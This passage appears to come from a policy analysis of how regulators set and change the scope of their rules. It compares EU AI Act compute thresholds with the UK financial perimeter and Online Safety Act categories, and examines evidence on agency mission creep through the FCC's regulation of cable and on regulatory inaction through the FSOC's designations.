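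Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. The postponement supports that view, since technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, found that only one of the requested standards had been published by then. But moving machinery and adding a ban were real changes of scope.

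Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation less than eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. Some American agencies take far longer to write a single rule. But the legislators had an unusually strong reason to hurry, since the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply on August 2. They could also have amended any part of the Act, but left the compute threshold unchanged.

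### Setting scope through guidance

In July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission published guidelines on who had to comply. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to give companies more clarity and answer their complaints about the burden.

The Act describes a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, but it sets no numerical threshold. The guidelines suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model above that threshold still falls outside the definition if its abilities are too narrow, as with one that only transcribes speech.

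The guidelines also generally treat a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original training took 6×10^25 FLOP, a company that used 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning would not take on a provider's duties, but one that used 3×10^25 would.

In a public consultation in April 2025, the Commission suggested a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models. It raised the number tenfold within three months, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council had a right to object. Raising the systemic-risk threshold tenfold would have required a delegated act and a wait of at least three months, unless both bodies cleared it sooner. The Commission therefore has more freedom to interpret a vague term in the Act than to change a number written into it.

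The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But they matter a good deal in practice because the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and allow fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

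Guidelines also constrain the Commission to some extent. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a case about fines for a price-fixing cartel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A developer whose model took 5×10^22 FLOP can therefore be fairly confident that the Commission will leave it alone, but only until the Commission revises the guidelines, which it can do whenever it considers this necessary.

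A developer just above the threshold in the guidelines has fewer options. EU courts generally annul only acts that have binding legal effects, so a direct challenge to the guidelines would probably fail. The developer would have to wait for the Commission to enforce its interpretation, then persuade a court that it was wrong. Few companies will risk a large fine to do this, so the threshold has much of the force of a binding rule.

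### The British financial perimeter

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its financial regulators have long had to deal with new products that fall outside their rules. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it a crime to carry on a "regulated activity" without authorization or an exemption. The Act lets the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, set the list of regulated activities by order. This list sets the boundary of regulation, which people in the industry call the perimeter. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) writes rules for firms inside the perimeter but cannot move it.

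Both houses of Parliament must approve any order that the Treasury thinks will bring a new activity within regulation. In an urgent case, the order can take effect first, but it lapses unless Parliament approves it within 28 days. An order that only removes activities takes effect unless either house votes to annul it. Expanding the perimeter is therefore at step 3 on the scale of discretion and shrinking it is at step 4, although a minister decides instead of the regulator.

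Parliamentary approval is a fairly weak check. Members can accept or reject an order but cannot amend it, and the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, which has not rejected an order of any kind since 1979. Persuading the Treasury to propose an order is usually harder than getting Parliament to approve it.

The FCA does this mainly through publicity. Since 2019, it has published a report on the perimeter, describing products that harm consumers but lie outside its powers and recommending changes where it sees a need. The report creates a public record of when the regulator raised a problem, though it does not oblige the Treasury to act. Such a record would be useful in an AI law whose regulator could not change the threshold itself.

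### Five years to regulate buy-now-pay-later

Buy-now-pay-later lenders such as Klarna let shoppers split a payment into interest-free installments. They grew under an exemption for interest-free credit that customers repay within 12 months in no more than 12 installments. The exemption made sense for a shop that let a customer pay a bill in stages, but large lenders were soon using it to finance millions of online purchases.

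In February 2021, a review led by Christopher Woolard, a former interim head of the FCA, called for urgent regulation of these products. It found that their use had nearly quadrupled in 2020, to £2.7 billion. The government agreed the same day that it should regulate them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Woolard Review; the government promises to regulate |
| October 2021 | First Treasury consultation |
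| June 2022 | The Treasury publishes its decisions |
| February 2023 | Consultation on a draft order |
| October 2024 | A new government consults on a revised draft |
| July 2025 | The Treasury makes the order after Parliament approves it |
| July 2026 | Regulation begins |

The process took five years and five months. The Treasury and Parliament took up the first four years and five months, and the last year gave the FCA time to write its rules and lenders time to prepare. By the FCA's figures, lending had passed £13 billion in 2024, nearly five times the amount in the Woolard Review.

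Part of the delay came from a drafting problem. Many harmless arrangements also used the exemption, and the Treasury did not want to impose consumer credit rules on a dentist who let patients pay in installments. The final order covers credit from separate lenders and leaves out credit that merchants provide themselves. But drafting difficulties alone do not explain why the Treasury made little visible progress for more than a year and a half after publishing a draft in February 2023. It could also have used the urgent procedure at any point.

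In the meantime, the FCA used general consumer law in 2022 to get four lenders to change contract terms that it considered unfair. But it could not require the lenders to check whether customers could afford to repay, because that duty applied only inside the perimeter.

A similar delay would matter more for AI. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it will grow more than 6,000-fold in five years and five months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Treasury, since changing one number takes less drafting than regulating a new kind of lending. But most of the time went on consultation and waiting for political decisions, and changing an AI threshold could involve both.

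### Thresholds under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 makes online services responsible for reducing illegal and harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Most of the Act's basic duties apply to services of every size. The Act also places extra duties on three categories of service, but it does not set how large a service must be to fall into them.

Parliament instead authorised the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to set thresholds after research and advice from Ofcom. A minister who departs from the advice must publish reasons. Ofcom then determines which services meet the thresholds and registers them. It must also list services approaching the top category, including those with at least 75 percent of the required users, which gives companies some warning.

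Ofcom published its advice in March 2024, and the thresholds took effect in February 2025, 16 months after the Act became law. A service falls into Category 1, which has the most duties, if it uses a system that recommends content and has more than 34 million monthly users in the UK. The threshold is 7 million if the service also lets users share other users' content.

These thresholds leave out small sites that host very harmful material, such as forums that encourage suicide. Parliament had amended the bill so that a minister could place a service in Category 1 because of its features, even if it had few users. Ofcom still recommended conditions based on user numbers, and the minister accepted them, so the power to widen scope was not used to include these sites.

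The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, feared that the thresholds would also put the encyclopedia in Category 1, although few people had that site in mind. Services in that category have to offer adult users a way to verify their identity and let them filter out content from people who have not done so. Wikipedia relies on volunteers, many of them anonymous, and the foundation argued that filtering out their edits could leave articles incoherent or open to manipulation. It said that to stay out of Category 1 it might have to cut Wikipedia's UK audience by about three-quarters or disable important features.

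The foundation and a volunteer editor challenged the thresholds in the High Court, arguing that the minister had set them irrationally and violated human rights. Mr Justice Johnson dismissed the case in August 2025. Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia was in Category 1, so part of the complaint was premature. But the judge warned that the ruling did not give the government a "green light" to impose rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia. If Ofcom put the site in Category 1 and it could not operate as a result, he said, the minister might have to consider amending the thresholds or creating an exemption.

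The case shows a weakness in thresholds based on size and features. Wikipedia has a large audience and software that helps editors find pages to check, but it works very differently from a social network. Ofcom has to apply the conditions as the minister wrote them and cannot exempt a service just because including it seems senseless. The AI Act handles this better because it lets the provider of a model above the compute threshold argue that its model is an exception.

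### Speed, clarity and blame

| | EU AI Act | British financial perimeter | Online Safety Act categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets scope | Commission, within the Act's limits | Treasury | Secretary of State |
| Role of the legislature | Either body can block a delegated act | Both houses must approve an expansion | Both houses approved the thresholds |
| Role of the regulator | The Commission itself regulates general-purpose models | The FCA reports on gaps | Ofcom advises, then applies the thresholds |
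| Time taken | Threshold unchanged two years after the Act took effect | Five years and five months for buy-now-pay-later | 16 months to set the first thresholds |

The AI Act has the fastest procedure on paper. After the Commission has drafted a delegated act and consulted national experts, the act could be in force about three months after adoption. But the Commission has not changed the threshold, and the Treasury did not use its own urgent procedure for buy-now-pay-later. In both cases the procedure mattered less than whether the body in charge wanted to act. The Online Safety Act's thresholds took 16 months, which was comparatively quick, perhaps because the extra duties could not apply to anyone until the minister acted. An AI law could create similar pressure by making its threshold expire unless the regulator renews or replaces it.

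British financial law is the clearest of the three regimes. A firm can usually find out from an order whether it needs authorization, and it has good reason to check because getting this wrong can be a crime. The AI Act combines a numerical threshold, a capability test, a possible exception and a possible designation, supplemented by guidelines. A developer well above the threshold knows that it has to notify the Commission, but one slightly below it cannot be sure of staying out of scope. This added uncertainty comes with the ability to cover a dangerous model that a fixed number would miss. The Online Safety Act sets clear user numbers, but Wikipedia's position depends partly on how Ofcom interprets "content recommender system".

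The buy-now-pay-later delay is easy to blame on the government, because the FCA had no power to expand the perimeter, an official review had called for urgent action, and the Treasury had promised it. Voters could hold successive governments responsible, although installment credit probably decided few votes.

In the EU, the Commission is mainly responsible if the compute threshold goes out of date, because only it can adopt the delegated act or propose a new law. Parliament and the Council can block a change but cannot require one. They also share some of the responsibility, because they could have changed the threshold or set a deadline when they amended the Act in 2026.

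Responsibility is hardest to trace under the Online Safety Act. A minister can defend the thresholds by citing Ofcom's advice, Ofcom can say that it only advised, and both can point out that Parliament approved the result. The families of people harmed by a small forum outside Category 1 would have to work out which of the three was responsible for its exclusion.

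## Do regulators expand their own remit?

British law stops the FCA and Ofcom from changing their own scope, and the FRONTIER Act would let its regulator raise thresholds but not lower them. These limits guard against mission creep, the growth of an agency's activity beyond the purpose its legislature gave it. Few researchers have measured mission creep, though many people assume that it happens.

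### Three kinds of growth

An agency's work can grow because the legislature orders it to do more, because the agency claims more for itself, or because the technology it regulates spreads. Only the second is mission creep, but all three increase rules, staff and spending, which are the usual measures of growth.

Suppose an AI regulator covers 10 developers in its first year and 40 in its fifth. Of the 30 new developers, 8 were added because Congress lowered the compute threshold, 17 because they trained their first model above the threshold, and 5 because the regulator read the statute's phrase "used to train" more broadly. The fourfold increase in coverage would therefore overstate how far the regulator had expanded its own remit.

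Legislatures order a lot of regulatory growth. Yackee and Yackee, in *From Legislation to Regulation*, counted 1,056 statutes between 1900 and 1990 that gave the US Department of the Interior power to make rules, or more than 11 a year. Congress seldom took any of these powers back. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021), which compares American and German law, suggests that statutes such as the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation, may also keep prompting new rules long after they pass. In a yearly count, those later rules would look like the agency's own initiative. Researchers also have not agreed on what to treat as one legal rule.

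Advocates often blur these distinctions. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, complains of agencies that expand without approval from Congress or the executive. Its *"Mission Creep" Leads to Costly Duplication and Ineffectiveness* summarizes a case study of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which began with communicable diseases and now also works on chronic disease, birth defects and injuries. By the case study's count, the CDC duplicates the work of more than 19 other agencies. But Congress added "Prevention" to the agency's name in 1992, and in 2000 ordered it to set up its center on birth defects. The overlap may well waste money, but Congress ordered much of the growth behind it.

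Some critics accuse agencies of mission creep for doing work that the law assigns to them. Lee points out in *Beyond Agency Core Mission* that statutes rarely name an agency's "core mission" and that the idea has no basis in legal doctrine. In 1977, Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission the job of enforcing the law against bribing foreign officials. Commentators have faulted the agency for enforcing it, on the grounds that its real job is to protect investors.

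### What officials might want

The economist William Niskanen gave the classic theory of agency growth in 1971. He assumed that officials want the largest budget they can get, because pay, power and prestige tend to rise with it. The agency knows what its work costs and the legislature does not, so the agency can propose a package of work and funding that the legislature must accept or reject as a whole.

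Suppose Congress values the oversight of n AI developers at 10n − 0.1n² million dollars a year, so each extra developer adds a little less value than the one before. Each developer costs $6 million a year to oversee. Congress would do best with 20 developers, where oversight is worth $160 million and costs $120 million. The agency proposes 40, where the value and the cost are both $240 million, so Congress has no reason to refuse. The agency ends up covering twice as many developers as Congress would have chosen if it had known the costs.

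Regulators fit this theory less well than agencies that provide services. Companies bear most of the cost of a rule, so a regulator can widen its scope without getting a larger budget, and may then have to cover more with the same staff. The theory would apply better to an AI regulator that charged every covered company a fee and kept the money. Some people also expect fee funding to make a regulator serve the industry it regulates, but *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of the research, found relatively little evidence for this.

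The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1989 that agencies often prefer autonomy to a wider remit. Officials want a task they know how to do, with few rivals or overseers. New work brings new critics and may require different skills. Lee quotes Wilson's observation that an agency will resist tasks "that seem incompatible with its dominant culture". J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of drug enforcement.

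Reputation is the third candidate. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power*, a history of drug regulation at the FDA, describes the agency's reputation for competence and vigilance as both the main source of its power and a constraint on it. Officials who depend on such a reputation have reason to claim authority over a new product if ignoring it would make them look negligent, and to avoid one they would probably regulate badly.

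The three theories lead to different predictions about an AI regulator:

| Situation | Niskanen | Wilson | Carpenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress offers a large budget for an unrelated program | Accepts | Resists | Accepts if it expects to do the work well |
| A dangerous model appears below the compute threshold | Claims it if more funding would follow | Claims it if it disrupts the regulator's existing work | Claims it if inaction would look negligent |
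| Another agency starts to regulate AI developers | Competes for the funding | Defends its own territory | Acts if the rival would make it look weak |

Officials may also want a broad remit because they believe in the work. *Agency, Activism, and the Expansion of the Regulatory State* (Topel, 2023) models how people who favor more regulation tend to join agencies that share their goals. Courts and politicians restrain these agencies but cannot fully remove the bias, so the agencies regulate too much on average. The excess is largest when the problem is least harmful and oversight is weak. This is a reason to expect the regulator's bias, b, to be positive in Holmström's model. Topel recommends more precise statutes, so that courts defer less to biased agencies. *Loper Bright* has since ended much of that deference, so Topel's model would now predict less overregulation.

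Presidents may even choose biased officials on purpose. In Bubb and Warren's model in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, a President appoints agency heads with strong views because they work harder to gather information, and then has someone more moderate review their decisions. An AI regulator will need a lot of information that developers do not publish, so some bias might be worth accepting to get officials who will look for it. These models show how overreach could arise, but not how common it is.

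### What the studies measured

Jordana and Levi-Faur (2010), in *Exploring Trends and Variations in Agency Scope*, compared regulators in 16 policy areas and 48 countries and found that agencies' scope had expanded quickly since the late 1990s, often because governments extended the use of regulatory agencies to new sectors. Agencies covering several sectors were more common in Europe than in Latin America, and in smaller countries than in bigger ones. The difference between small and big countries is easier to explain by small countries' incentive to combine regulators than by greater ambition among their officials.

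That suggests governments drove much of the growth, although the study classifies what agencies cover and does not trace who made each decision. *Agency proliferation and the globalization of the regulatory state* (Jordana, Fernández-i-Marín and Bianculli, 2018) introduces a larger dataset of 799 agencies in 115 countries, but it too records agencies' institutional features rather than who made each decision. Carrigan and Poole conclude from their review that regulators seldom control their own formal structure, which usually results from political bargaining.

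In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) come closer to measuring change that agencies make themselves. They followed 142 independent US agencies from 1933 to 2011, recording every purpose that an agency added to or removed from its mission statement in the government's official manual. Judging by their averages, an agency added a purpose about once every nine years and dropped one about once every eleven, so missions grew slowly.

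Timing mattered more than the amount of change. An agency that changed its mission in the year before Congress passed a law affecting it was over seven times as likely to be abolished. Agencies that made the change after the law passed seemed to face a lower risk than usual. If the early changes caused the abolitions, officials have a strong reason to wait for Congress to act first. But early changes appear in only about 1 percent of the yearly observations (roughly 50), and an agency already in trouble might both rewrite its mission and attract legislation. Boin and colleagues also acknowledge that a mission statement may not reflect what an agency does.

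Researchers can also check whether agencies use the powers they already have. Yackee and Yackee took 390 statutes from 1947 to 1987 that gave new rulemaking power to the Interior Department, which had 17 rule-writing agencies, and looked for final rules that cited each statute.

| Wording of the statute | Statutes | Led to at least one final rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agency must make rules | 72 | 45 (63%) |
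| The agency may make rules | 318 | 115 (36%) |
| All | 390 | 160 (41%) |

Allowing more time made almost no difference. Among statutes passed by 1980, which had at least ten years to lead to a proposed rule, the overall figure was 42 percent. Officials trying to expand their remit would presumably have used more of the powers Congress gave them.

But the study cannot rule out overreach, because it did not compare the content of the rules with what Congress wanted. It leaves out guidance, which can set scope in practice, as the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do. It also leaves out powers granted before 1947, although many of the department's proposed rules relied on them. An agency that wanted to stretch its authority would probably look for an old, broad statute.

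An agency that seems to most of Congress to be overreaching may also be doing what the committees that oversee it want. Yackee and Yackee describe earlier research which found that the Federal Trade Commission's policy in the 1970s followed the preferences of its congressional oversight committees.

Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, expects a regulator to claim authority over a new technology when its reputation is at stake, either because new information suggests serious harm or because a rival regulator is moving in or has failed to act when it should have. Four FDA case histories support this: gene therapy, complex laboratory tests, tissue transplants and human cloning. The cloning claim was especially bold. In 1998, the FDA announced that it had jurisdiction and told researchers to apply to it before trying to clone a human being, without formally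 setting out its legal basis. However, the FDA claimed authority in all four cases, so a fuller test would include technologies that caused similar alarm but that the agency left alone.

Adding functions can make a regulator worse at its job. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, found that regulators with other major functions performed less well in the White House budget office's ratings of federal programs. One such agency, the Minerals Management Service, regulated offshore drilling, promoted it and collected revenue from it. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the Interior Department split these functions among three bodies. Carrigan argues that combining functions can still be better than dividing them if the tasks need close coordination. The study doesn't examine whether agencies seek extra functions, but its main finding gives officials a good reason to turn them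 down.

Newer projects use software to connect rules with the statutes they cite. The Mercatus Center's *RegAuthorities* does this to find out whether ambiguous statutes lead to more regulation. The Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that sues agencies, has used AI to build a similar database, which McLaughlin and Scacchi describe in *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI*. It links every part of the federal code of regulations to a statute and separates general grants of power from specific ones. McLaughlin and Scacchi chose a language model for the sorting by testing several on 18 statutes they had classified by hand (*Introduction to the Nondelegation Project*, 2025), which is a small test for a tool that has to sort the whole code.

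These databases can identify agencies that rely heavily on vague statutes, and those agencies are a sensible place to look for scope creep. The databases cannot show that a rule went further than Congress wanted, because Congress may have been vague on purpose. The citations are also incomplete and imprecise. Yackee and Yackee found that about 6 percent of the Interior Department's proposed rules cited no authority. When a statute contained several grants of power, agencies rarely specified which one they were using.

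Officials describe their work as more modest than empire building. *Working with Statutes*, which draws on interviews with dozens of them, portrays agencies as custodians that try to keep a statute working long after the politicians who passed it have gone. Officials rely on the text and on an evolving understanding of the agency's mission. People who stretched a statute in good faith would probably describe their work in much the same way.

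### The FCC and cable television

The FCC once said it had no power over a new industry, asked Congress for that power, did not get it, and then regulated the industry anyway.

Cable television started around 1950 in places with poor reception. A company put up a tall antenna and ran wires from it to customers' homes. The FCC unintentionally helped create the demand through a policy, adopted in 1952, of giving as many communities as possible their own local station instead of building a regional or national system. Harris, in *A Survey of Cable Television's Past, Present and Future Challenges*, names this policy and geography as two causes of cable's beginnings.

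The Communications Act of 1934 applies to "all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio", but its detailed provisions dealt mainly with broadcasters and with common carriers such as telephone companies. In 1959, the FCC concluded that cable companies were neither. It accepted that cable might be hurting local broadcasters, but it could not tell how much and refused to regulate on that basis. It asked Congress for legislation instead. A bill reached the Senate floor and then went back to committee.

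The number of known cable systems grew from 550 in 1959 to 1,847 by late 1965. At first, most systems improved the reception of nearby stations, but the number using microwave relays to import distant stations rose from 50 in 1959 to 250 in 1964. Some signals traveled more than 665 miles. Small local stations suddenly had to compete with stations from big cities.

The FCC extended its control over cable television in stages. It began by restricting the microwave companies that supplied cable systems, which were common carriers and therefore already within its power. In 1965, it required cable systems that used microwave to carry local stations and not to show the same programs as those stations within 15 days of the local broadcast. In 1966, it applied its rules to all cable systems and barred them from bringing new distant signals into the 100 largest markets without its approval. It again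 asked Congress for explicit authority that year, without success.

Thirteen days after the FCC adopted the 1966 rules, the broadcaster Midwest Television complained about cable companies bringing Los Angeles stations into San Diego. The FCC restricted the companies' expansion until it could hold hearings. An appeals court ruled that the FCC had no authority to do this, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968). Justice Harlan wrote that Congress could not have foreseen cable in 1934 and had given the FCC broad powers because the field was changing so fast. He did not hold the FCC's requests for legislation against it, because he thought agencies should feel free to ask Congress for clarification. But he recognized only a power "reasonably ancillary" to the FCC's regulation of broadcast television.

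That test has no obvious limit, because an agency can usually argue that a new industry affects one it already regulates. In 1969, the FCC told cable systems with more than 3,500 subscribers to produce their own programs. The Supreme Court upheld this rule by 5 votes to 4 in 1972, in *United States v. Midwest Video Corp.*, although Chief Justice Burger, who cast the deciding vote, thought it strained the limits of the FCC's jurisdiction. In 1976, the FCC ordered larger systems to build capacity for at least 20 channels and open some of them to the public and to other programmers. The Supreme Court struck down those rules in 1979, holding that they imposed the duties of a common carrier on cable companies and were not reasonably ancillary to regulating broadcasting.

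The FCC also gave up some power without a court order. In 1980, it repealed its limits on distant signals after its own research found that cable did little harm to local stations. Congress passed the Cable Communications Policy Act in 1984, 25 years after the FCC first asked for a law. The Act confirmed the FCC's jurisdiction over cable, left franchising to local governments and freed most systems from controls on their basic rates.

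### Creep or adaptation?

People who see the episode as mission creep can point out that the statute's wording was the same in 1966 as in 1959. The FCC claimed the power after Congress had considered granting it and had not done so. Its rules shielded the broadcasters it already regulated from a competitor, which hurt viewers who wanted more channels. It also extended its regulation from microwave relays to cable signals, then to programs, and finally to the number of channels a company had to build.

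People who see the FCC's claim over cable as adaptation can reply that the industry changed greatly between 1959 and 1966. Cable fell within the plain words of the Act, and the FCC had asked Congress first. A House committee agreed that cable's growth threatened the local stations that Congress wanted the FCC to foster. The Supreme Court stopped the agency when it went too far, and Congress eventually confirmed its jurisdiction. Without the FCC's claim, the country might have had no federal rules for cable until 1984. But their absence might have done little damage, given what the agency had learned about distant signals by 1980.

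The rules of 1965 and 1966 seem better described as adaptation. The FCC was responding to a real change that affected work Congress had given it, even though it overestimated the harm. The later rules on programs and channels are better described as mission creep, because they had more to do with the FCC's hopes for cable than with protecting local stations.

Niskanen's theory fits the episode poorly, since an agency seeking a larger budget would have claimed this growing industry in 1959. The FCC claimed authority over cable once cable seemed to threaten its existing work, as Wilson's theory predicts. It did so after new information about harm emerged, as in Maor's account of the FDA. A court today would probably give more weight to the FCC's 1959 statement, because the Supreme Court later counted the FDA's past denials of authority over tobacco against it.

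### A small regulator with a few rich companies

Most of this evidence comes from large or long-established agencies, whereas an AI regulator would probably start small. Boin and colleagues found that agencies in the bottom quarter by budget were about three times as likely as others to be abolished in a given year. Those created with an expiry date faced well over twice the usual risk. Under the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have an expiry date and probably a small budget, so its officials would have good reason not to provoke Congress.

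The companies an AI regulator dealt with could easily afford to sue over a doubtful claim of authority or complain to Congress about it. In Topel's model, stronger oversight of that kind reduces overregulation. But the companies might not oppose every expansion. Midwest Television wanted the FCC to restrict its cable competitors, and a leading AI developer might welcome a lower threshold that covered cheaper rivals. It would be well placed to argue for one, because the regulator would depend on a few such companies for much of its information. The start-ups and universities that a lower threshold would cover have less money to challenge it in court.

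The staff's bias is hard to predict. Many of the experts willing to accept a government salary would probably worry about AI, as Topel's model implies. Others would come from AI companies or hope to work for them later, which could make them reluctant to widen the law's scope.

Concern for reputation would probably push an AI regulator to widen its scope. Officials who ignored a model that someone later used in an attack would face far more criticism than officials who asked a harmless developer for a few reports. Alarming new information and rival regulators, the two triggers Maor identifies, are both common in AI. The regulator may therefore claim wider scope in bursts after incidents, when it has had little time to study the evidence.

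A numerical threshold makes some kinds of scope creep difficult. In *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions*, another Pacific Legal Foundation report, Bull (2025) looked at the statutes behind major rules in two separate years. Bull argues that Congress often gives agencies detailed directions, but finds that it almost never sets a standard that depends on technical fact-finding, such as the maximum amount of lead in drinking water. A federal AI law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be unusual in setting one. The regulator could not pass off a lower number as an interpretation of the statute. With so few companies covered, outsiders could also list each new one and work out whether Congress, the regulator or the technology had brought it in.

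The regulator would have more room to expand by reinterpreting the words around the number, such as "used to train", and by moving into neighboring industries. It could argue, much as the FCC did, that it cannot supervise AI developers properly without also making rules for the cloud companies that rent them computers.

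## Do regulators leave gaps they could have closed?

A regulator can also make the opposite mistake and fail to use its power to extend or correct its scope. The Treasury made this kind of mistake when it delayed regulating buy-now-pay-later credit, since the FCA had no power to move the perimeter itself. The European Commission may be making another by leaving its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. If so, the law remains too broad.

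A regulator that did not regulate a product may have looked at it and rightly concluded that it was harmless. A critic who alleges neglect has to show that the regulator had the power to act and that the statute's purpose called for using it.

### Four causes of inaction

A regulator may leave a gap open because procedure makes a new rule too slow to write or too easy to challenge in court, or because it lacks staff and money. Companies that a wider scope would cover may persuade officials to leave them out, or a President or minister may tell the regulator not to act. These causes look alike from outside, but they should leave different evidence.

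| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The regulator starts rules but finishes them late or loses them in court | It is no quicker when it can legally skip steps |
| Lack of staff and money | Routine work is late too, and output rises with the budget | It has money to spare but avoids one subject |
| Industry influence | It covers some companies but not similar ones that lobby | It also ignores companies that never lobbied |
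| Political instruction | Policy reverses when the government changes | Inaction continues under leaders who want action |

Industry influence and political instruction are the hardest to separate, because a company can lobby the White House instead of the agency. The best evidence would be a staff memo that recommended action and a record of who rejected it. Such documents often take years to become public, if they ever do.

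### Has rulemaking ossified?

Rulemaking ossifies when procedure and litigation slow it so much that agencies seldom update their rules. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) traces the classic statement of this idea to a 1992 article by the law professor Thomas McGarity. He argued that the courts, the White House and Congress had all made rulemaking harder since the mid-1970s, and he blamed the courts most. Under a doctrine called hard look review, judges required an agency to explain its decision in detail, justify any departure from past policy and consider alternatives. Agencies assembled huge records in response to defend each rule. McGarity thought this led them to regulate late or not at all, abandon proposals and resort to less proper methods.

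Another law professor, Richard Pierce, reasoned that an agency will write few rules if it expects each one to take five to ten years and to have only a 50 percent chance of surviving in court. At those odds, each surviving rule requires 10 to 20 years of rulemaking on average.

Yackee and Yackee tested the thesis on the Interior Department, where they found 2,792 proposed rules and 2,718 final ones between 1950 and 1990. The yearly averages for both rose by more than half after 1975, when they should have fallen if procedure had obstructed rulemaking. Of the nine agencies that existed both before and after 1975, three wrote fewer rules in the later period, but one of them, the Bureau of Mines, had lost much of its work to other agencies. The Fish and Wildlife Service increased its output by more than 170 percent after Congress gave it the job of listing endangered species. Changes in what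 Congress asked for seem to explain these trends better than changes in procedure.

An earlier study with a wider sample, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that they could still issue many rules fairly quickly. Procedural constraints even seemed to speed rules up, although that effect weakened or reversed for proposals pending for a long time. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and the time a rule took. The Cato Institute usually wants less regulation, but its *What Regulatory Ossification* also concludes that ossification is hardly a government-wide problem.

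Pierce was not persuaded, and in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he points to the many experts on particular agencies who consider ossification a serious problem. He proposes using their judgment to decide how long is too long for a rulemaking to take. Some of those experts presumably want more rules than they get, but they also know about rules that officials decided were not worth proposing, which a count of published proposals cannot include. A count also gives a rule protecting one rare plant the same weight as a rule that costs an industry billions. Yackee and Yackee accept that the average rule may have a very different history from the few that get stuck.

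Estimates of how long rules take depend heavily on the starting point. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) put a rule on silica dust on its agenda in 1997, proposed it in 2013 and finished it in 2016, which was 19 years after the rule joined the agenda but only two and a half years after the proposal. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that 58 significant OSHA standards had taken more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. OSHA is unusually slow. Van Arsdale and Frazier collected estimates from agencies in 2023 that ranged from six months to more than four years, and these are probably a better guide to other agencies.

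A rule changing an AI threshold should need less analysis than a rule on silica, because it could affect a few dozen companies and change one number. But some of those companies could afford a long lawsuit, so the regulator would still have reason to build a large record before changing the threshold.

### The council that stopped designating companies

Designation was meant to let regulators close gaps without writing a general rule. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose voting members are mostly the heads of federal financial regulators. The Council can designate a single non-bank company, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the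 Council.

The Council made its first designations in July 2013, three years after Congress created it. It has designated four companies, and none is still under supervision.

| Company | Designated | Released | How it was released |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after its assets fell by more than half |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
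| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court order |

MetLife, a large insurer, sued, and in 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington threw out its designation. In its 2012 guidance, the Council had indicated that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife, it assumed the distress and considered only what would follow, without admitting the change in approach. It had also refused to weigh what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018, after the administration changed.

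GE Capital's release suggests that designation can work, since the company sold off much of its business and became less of a danger. Prudential's release is harder to defend on those grounds, because the company had more assets then than when the Council designated it. But size is only one of the factors the Council considers.

The Council then changed its guidance each time the presidency changed parties. In 2019, it decided to look first at risky activities across the industry and to designate a company only after estimating the likelihood of distress and comparing costs with benefits. It dropped those requirements in November 2023. In March 2026, it voted unanimously to propose bringing back most of the 2019 version, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes the effect as a longer and narrower path to designation. The Council has used guidance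 to make its power harder to exercise, although Congress has not changed that power.

American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the Financial Stability Oversight Council has not designated a company for supervision in more than a decade. Lack of money is unlikely to be the reason, because the Council is funded by fees on large financial companies instead of yearly appropriations. Politics explains the changes in guidance but not why President Biden's appointees designated no companies. Procedure may be part of the reason, since they took almost three years to replace the 2019 guidance and then had only 14 months to use the new version. They may also have found no company that needed supervision, but outsiders cannot check that without the Council's confidential files.

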